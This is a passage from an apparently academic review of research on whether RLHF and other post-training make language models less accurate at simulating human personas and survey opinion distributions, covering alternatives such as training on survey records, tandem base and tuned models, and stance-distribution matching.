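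Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, ran a matched persona test on Llama 3.1 70B at each stage of its post-training into Tülu 3. Each persona described a real respondent to the World Values Survey in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion and general outlook. The test covered 12 countries and six questions, with 10,000 answers in total. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a value of 1 means the personas varied as much as the people did.

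| Stage | Spread in five Western countries | Spread in seven other countries | Answers that matched the respondent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| Imitation | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 0.83 | 0.45 | 50.6% |

The base model's personas varied too much in every country. Imitation reduced this variation by about a third in Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, and by almost two thirds in Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. The later stages hardly changed the variation. Accuracy for individuals stayed about the same throughout, and always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored slightly higher, at 52.6%.

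Some narrowing was expected, because Ziaei had each model give its single most likely answer for each persona. People with the same profile often disagree, so even ideal guesses from these profiles would keep only about 31% of the real spread. The tuned models' wrong answers were also less extreme than the base model's. However, the base model matched the survey most closely at the level of whole populations among the eleven models that Ziaei tested without further training, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, though it received its prompt as plain text to continue, while the others received chat instructions.

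Ziaei's most striking example is a question about whether a man can be justified in beating his wife. GPT-4o answered "never" for every persona, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Raters would prefer "never", so the argument about approval predicts this result. But "never" was also the most common answer in the survey as a whole, so a model that had only learnt to give the typical answer would also choose it for every persona.

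### Raters' values or gaps in the text

A Western tilt in a model's default answers could come from raters, from mostly English training text or from the example answers the model learns to imitate. Durmus and colleagues compared models with different amounts of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3 3B. Imitating example answers set the model's positions on subjects such as abortion, and later preference training barely changed them. This held for three training methods and two datasets, one of which, HH-RLHF, consists of human raters' choices.

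Models built outside the West lean the same way. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the default opinions of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, were closest to those of people in the United States and Chile, and not especially close to those of people in China. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested models built for India and found that they did not match Indian opinion, even when prompts drew attention to culture. One of them, Sarvam-M, leaned further towards American opinion than the Mistral model it was based on. American raters alone are therefore unlikely to explain the tilt. They could still influence it indirectly, because developers in many countries train their models on answers written by American models.

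Missing text does not fully explain the difference either. If the base model in Ziaei's test had seen less text about Nigerians than about Australians, its answers for Nigerians might be expected to vary less, but the difference appeared only after imitation. The gap in text may still have mattered, with its effect hidden by the base model's excess variety. A model trained to give its best guess would then fall back on a single answer for the people its text covers least. Narrow examples could also reduce variety without any gap in the text, since training towards one cultural value can weaken a model's ability to express the opposite one.

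Ryan and colleagues found the clearest sign of a cultural bias in the reward itself. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The model's ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. For the question "Where are you from?", it scored answers naming English-speaking Western countries higher than answers naming countries in the Middle East or Africa. Training on a reward like this could distort a persona.

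Yet the language model trained with that reward model still ranked countries much as its base model did, rather than adopting the reward model's ranking. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions rarely came up in training, so the bias had little effect. The reward model was also trained on GPT-4's judgements, as were two of the other assistants. Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the four trained on human preferences, but its developer never released the version from before that stage, so its increased agreement with Americans could have come from earlier training by imitation.

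This evidence mostly concerns the opinions a model gives by default. Raters could reward a stereotyped Russian persona when a prompt asks for a Russian without changing those default opinions, and none of these experiments trained a model on human ratings of national personas. The closest experiment is *PLURAL* (2026), which used DPO to train a separate model for each country on preferences specific to that country. The models moved towards the values of their target countries, so training on preferences can make a model more culturally accurate when the preferences differ by country. But the models differed less than the countries do, even though the data contained the differences, which suggests that DPO itself preserved only some of them.

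## Training models on records of real people instead of on approval

If training on approval makes personas inaccurate, training towards a different target should help. Researchers have tried rewarding a model for staying in character, training it on records of what people said or did, and keeping the usual reward while specifying how often each view should appear.

### Training a model to stay in character

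Some developers tune models for role-play, for instance on dialogue from literature. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models produce a realistic population. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and country to hobbies, and gave them to eight tuned models. In the role of each persona, the models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral situations and introduced themselves. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 Americans from Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind the Columbia digital twins.

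Their fidelity score measures whether a persona shows the personality that its prompt assigned. The prompt set each trait to low, neutral or high, and fidelity is the rank correlation between that level and the persona's score on the questionnaire. Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona near them. Each person's 44 answers mark a point in a 44-dimensional space, and a persona counts as near if it falls within a sphere around that point, just wide enough to reach a fixed number of the person's nearest neighbours. At a coverage of 0.16, 84% of the people have no persona that answers roughly as they do.

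The table shows results for two tuned models as they are trained further for role-play. The gap is Cohen's $d$ between personas with high and low levels of the same trait, averaged over five traits.

| Model | Further training | Fidelity | Gap ($d$) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.92 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| CoSER Llama 8B | Imitation of characters | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.16 |
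| Qwen3 32B | None | 0.94 | 13.7 | 0.64 |
| CoSER Qwen 32B | Imitation of characters | 0.92 | 9.6 | 0.56 |
| HER 32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 11.0 | 0.38 |

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 separated its high and low personas by more than 6 standard deviations, while personality researchers call a difference of 2 "huge". That benchmark is a little unfair because it comes from comparing groups such as men and women, who weren't selected for their personality. If we sort people into equal thirds by their score on a normally distributed trait, the top third differs from the bottom third by a $d$ of about 4.1, and the rank correlation between a person's third and their score is 0.94. Real people could therefore match Qwen3's fidelity with less than a third of its gap, so the models do exaggerate the difference, but by less than the comparison with 2 suggests.

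Training for role-play reduced coverage in both model families. CoSER Llama chose the middle option for 84% of the questionnaire items, but it could still vary its answers, since it used a wider range than any other model on the moral situations. Coverage grew only slowly as Xiao and colleagues raised the number of personas from 50 to 1,100. The exact values of coverage are hard to interpret because the personas came from many countries and the human answers only from Americans, but this mismatch is present both before and after role-play training. The researchers tested no base models, so they cannot tell how much of the problem existed before any post-training.

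A different approach rewards consistency directly. Simulated patients with depression sometimes become cheerful after a single reply from a therapist. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) think RLHF contributes to this by pushing models towards cheerful helpfulness. They had a language model compare each line the persona spoke with the persona's description, giving 1 if the two were compatible and 0 if not. Reinforcement learning with this reward made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 58.5% more consistent as a conversation partner, 20.6% as a student and 37.6% as a patient.

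The judge in this experiment has only a description of each patient to go on. GPT-4o mini wrote those descriptions, so there are no real patients to compare the model's lines with. Suppose that real patients with some condition sound hopeful in 20% of their lines, and that the judge marks half of those lines as out of character. The real patients would score 0.90, and a caricature who despairs in every line would score 1.00. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats identity as static and may penalise people for changing their minds with good reason. An AI judge has replaced the human raters, but the reward still depends on how plausible a line seems, without checking it against a real person.

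In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) tuned two small models on forum posts by people with known Myers–Briggs types and on everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled with types. Myers–Briggs is a popular scheme of 16 personality types that many psychologists consider unreliable. The models then played pairs of characters in short scenes, and three AI judges guessed each character's type. The judges were significantly more accurate with the untuned models in 15 of 16 comparisons. For one model, correct guesses about whether a character was an introvert or an extravert fell from 60% to about 45% after tuning, below the 50% expected by chance.

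The judges often disagreed, and the researchers suspect that forum posts are poor training for conversation. They thought one character's farewell, "Love you lots!", was out of place at work. The test also favours caricature, because real introverts may be hard to recognise from a few lines about who should chair a meeting. A model that imitated them perfectly would then score badly.

### Training on how groups answered

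Survey records give a model something that neither a rater nor a judge can supply, which is the share of a group that gave each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP to train on these shares. The training part has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center and the answers of 22 American groups, such as Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000. For each question $q$ and group $g$, the model reads both and assigns a probability to each answer letter. Training minimises

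$$\mathbb{E}_{q,g}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid q,g)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid q,g)\big)\Big]$$

This is the forward, mass-covering divergence, so a model that gives everybody the majority answer pays for each minority it leaves out.

The researchers tested four base models on about 500 Pew questions from other surveys and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. After training, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers on the Pew questions fell from 0.173 to 0.106 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.138 to 0.094 for Llama 3 70B. On the General Social Survey, it fell from 0.206 to 0.121 for the 7B model and from 0.160 to 0.096 for the 70B model. Spreading answers evenly across the options would have scored 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey, while redrawing a sample from the same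 human respondents gave about 0.03. Training therefore closed a good part of the gap between the models and the human respondents, but a large gap remained.

The gains carried over to groups that were not in the training data. For Llama 2 7B, training closed 47% of the gap between the prompted model and the human resampling figure for the 22 groups in the training data, and 43% for other groups, including all the age groups. The model also learnt to adjust its answers to the group named. Among real Americans, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. The base model's answers did not show this pattern, but they showed it across all six education levels after the model was trained on just two of them.

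Each of these groups is defined by a single trait, so the training data don't show how young, religious Southerners differ from young Southerners in general, or which answers go together in the same person. A model could match the share of each group giving each answer in SubPOP and still be wrong about the relationships that Argyle and colleagues included in algorithmic fidelity.

Training on records of people's choices also improves predictions of their responses. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, which was trained on part of their Psych-201 collection, on experiments left out of its training and found an average improvement of $d = 0.28$, with a standard error of 0.10. This is more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning, although the two figures come from different models and sets of experiments. Centaur got better at predicting the next response from a transcript, which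 is a different skill from taking on a persona from a description.

### Using the records a base model already has

A base model has already trained on an enormous record of what people wrote. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that researchers who want to simulate people should start there. They describe an ideal base model as a mixture of speakers. If $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ the next message and $z$ a possible speaker, then

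$$p(u \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(u \mid c, z)$$

In effect, the model picks a person who might be speaking and then writes what that person might say. When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many people could be speaking, so the messages vary widely. A sample of one person's earlier messages narrows the possibilities. On this account, post-training makes the speaker almost the same regardless of context.

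Kang and colleagues had seven pairs of base and tuned models write a person's next message in Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and dialogues about tasks such as planning a trip. They compared the models' messages with real ones using MAUVE, a score that approaches 1 when two collections of text are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the AI chats, but their tuned versions scored substantially lower.

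The travel dialogues show one reason. Each traveller had a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened with a greeting, the real traveller and the base model both just said that they were well. The tuned model added that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seats. Tuned models mentioned three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did. Real travellers rarely recite their preferences like this, although any single such message seems reasonable and an assistant might welcome it.

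Base models sometimes generate messages that stray from the conversation or no longer fit what the person wanted. Kang and colleagues therefore tried a tandem model, in which a base model generates several candidate messages and a tuned model picks one without changing a word. The tandem kept nearly all of the base model's variety. It also came closest to matching the order in which people make requests and give information. Its divergence from people over three turns was 0.280, compared with about 0.33 for the base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for the tuned ones.

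However, using a tuned model to choose among a base model's candidates can reintroduce the bias from training on approval. Suppose the base model reproduces a group's 60/40 split between answers A and B, and writes eight candidates each time. If the tuned model always prefers B, it will choose B 98% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the eight candidates is B ($1 - 0.6^8$). Pairing the models is safe only if the tuned model selects for relevance and ignores the opinion expressed, and the experiments on dialogue did not test whether it does.

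A base model can also write the persona. In *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) had base models write life stories in response to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", then matched the stories to real survey respondents by demographics. A life story narrows down the speaker far more than a list of attributes does. When base models were given one of these stories before a question, their answers came closer to the spread of answers in Pew surveys than with other kinds of persona, including for under-represented groups.

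### Keeping the reward and fixing the spread of views

A developer may need one model that is both a good assistant and an accurate mimic of groups. Dierking and colleagues propose to keep the usual reward and penalty, and to add a second penalty when the mix of views in the model's answers departs from a chosen target. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi \,\|\, q\big)$$

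Here $p_\pi$ is the share of the model's answers that express each view, $q$ is the target share, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new penalty. In the best attainable model, the share of each view $s$ is a compromise between the share that ordinary RLHF would give it and the target:

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\,1-\alpha}\; q(s)^{\,\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

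In the earlier example, a group splits 60/40 between A and B, and B has a reward lead of 0.2. Ordinary training at $\beta = 0.1$ raised B's share to 83%. If the developer sets the group's real split as the target, B's share falls to 64% at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 44% at $\lambda = 1$. If the developer then removed the ordinary penalty, keeping $\lambda = 1$, B's share would still be only about 45%. Under ordinary RLHF, removing that penalty would raise it to 100%.

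The formula also shows a limit of the method for personas. The method changes how often each view appears but leaves the answers within a view exactly as RLHF would produce them. Farmers who oppose a policy would appear as often as they should, but they might still explain their opposition like an assistant.

The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, works on disagreements between two poles, such as deferring to authority and questioning it. The developer first sets a target distribution over a seven-point scale between the poles. A language model then rates how differently people at the two poles would answer each training prompt, and the new penalty applies only to prompts with high ratings. The model in training writes eight answers to each prompt. A judge, also a language model, places each answer on the scale and flags unusable ones, such as refusals or replies that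 never address the question.

The program keeps a running tally of about the last 256 usable answers. The reward for each new answer includes the natural logarithm of its position's target share divided by that position's recent share. If a position should make up 25% of answers and has recently made up 50%, another answer taking that position loses 0.69. If it has made up only 10%, the answer gains 0.92. Unusable answers receive a fixed penalty, so the model cannot avoid this adjustment by writing nonsense. An ordinary reinforcement-learning step then updates the model, and the process repeats.

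Dierking and colleagues tried this twice with a version of Llama 3 8B, each time also rewarding one side of a second disagreement. Divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second, where the reward partly worked against the target. On the rewarded disagreement, which had no target, the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% of default choices in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. Reward learning can therefore coexist with a spread of views, but the spread improves only where a developer has set a target for it.

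These targets were invented splits, not any group's survey answers. The tally also pools all prompts on the same disagreement. Suppose a group divides evenly on each of ten questions. A model that always took one side on five of them and the other side on the rest would match the pooled target exactly, yet on every question its total variation distance from the group would be 0.50. The researchers defend pooling on the grounds that an assistant need not change its stance each time it hears the same request, but a simulated survey needs that variation. They also did not test whether the method prevents the loss of steerability that one-sided training had caused.

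### The price of copying people

Records are scarce compared with text. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolating from their results that 25 times as much survey data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance on the Pew questions from 0.096 to 0.07, still more than twice the human resampling figure. Their training data came from 53 Pew surveys. Pew runs about 20 a year, so 25 times as many would take about 66 years at that rate.

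By then most of the answers would be out of date. The published tests hardly address this problem. Of the 14 Pew surveys used for testing, 12 were earlier than any in the training data, and the General Social Survey questions came from 2022, within the period the training data covered. The tests therefore mostly measured how well the model predicted past opinions, while a pollster wants to know what people will think of something new.

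What people say in surveys also differs from what they do. Kang and colleagues see a similar gap in ordinary text, where people describe their plans far more reliably than they carry them out. They suggest asking simulated people what they have just done instead of what they will do, since people usually describe their past actions more accurately than their future ones. Kang and colleagues also report that base models with life stories reproduced people's favouritism towards their own party in games about sharing and entrusting money. But these are simple choices in an artificial setting, and matching them does not establish that a model could predict whether somebody will take a medicine or change jobs.

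People's ignorance is also hard to imitate. Base and tuned models both have far more knowledge than most of the people they portray, and Kang and colleagues find it difficult to make either kind forget it. Base models make some typical human errors, but less often than people do.

A model that accurately represents a group will also reproduce its prejudices. Kang and colleagues accept this as part of realism when the output goes only to researchers or to another model, for example to test how moderators might handle an online community. Where the public might see the output, they suggest that the tuned model in a tandem could filter it. But if a fifth of the group holds a view that the filter blocks, the total variation distance between the filtered answers and the group's will be at least 0.20, so the developer has to either show the offensive view or accept that inaccuracy.

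Raters may dislike a more human model even when it isn't prejudiced. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct to imitate the advice that Reddit users gave to people with personal problems. A language model sorted replies into five approaches: supportive, constructively challenging, practical, indulgent and cynical. The researchers calculated how many approaches a model effectively used, from 1 if it always used the same one to 5 if it used all equally. The figure for the human replies was 4.08. Training raised the model's figure from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40.

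In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice compared the replies. They ranked the trained models above the original only 23% to 26% of the time, whether they considered what the advice seeker would want now or what would help in the long run. Yet the trained models were closer to the human record, so a developer who followed these rankings would have rejected them.

However, some of this variety didn't match how people had actually replied. When a Reddit user had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were cynical. Agreement with the approach of the actual human reply, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose only from 0.08 to about 0.21. The raters were also judging advice, and someone in trouble has good reason to prefer a kind assistant to an accurate imitation of a Reddit user.

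### Whether a better target proves approval was at fault

Training on survey data improved base models that had never been trained on approval. Before that training, Llama 2 7B barely did better than a guess that treats every answer as equally likely. The success of training on records therefore shows that the models lacked information about groups and that the right data can supply some of it. It does not by itself show that training on approval makes personas inaccurate.

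Suh and colleagues ran two further comparisons that help identify the cause. In one, they trained Llama 2 7B on the same surveys but used only each group's most common answer as the target. The distance on the Pew questions fell to 0.163, compared with 0.106 when the target was the full distribution. About 85% of the gain disappeared, even though the answers still came from real people and no rater was involved. Any training that targets a single best answer can erase the variation within a group, and training on approval is one of several examples.

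The other comparison started from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had already been trained with both imitation and RLHF. The table lists the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers for this model and its base model.

| Starting model | Pew, before survey training | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
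| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

Before survey training, the chat model did far worse than if it had given every answer equal probability, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Survey training nearly removed its disadvantage on the Pew questions but left a clear one on the other survey. Post-training had evidently done harm, but most of it was reversible. The results don't show how much of the harm came from imitation and how much from RLHF, though the advice study suggests that RLHF may have caused less of it. When Kumar and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B through its post-training, the share of supportive replies rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after imitation and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% by the end.

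To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same persona prompts. One copy would learn from raters' choices between portrayals, another from the recorded answers of the people portrayed, and a third from an AI judge's scores for consistency. The copies and the base model would then answer new questions that the same people had also answered. If the copy trained on raters' choices matched those people's answers less closely than the base model did, approval would be a cause of the inaccuracy. If it improved on the base model but by less than the copy trained on records, the problem would be information that approval leaves out.
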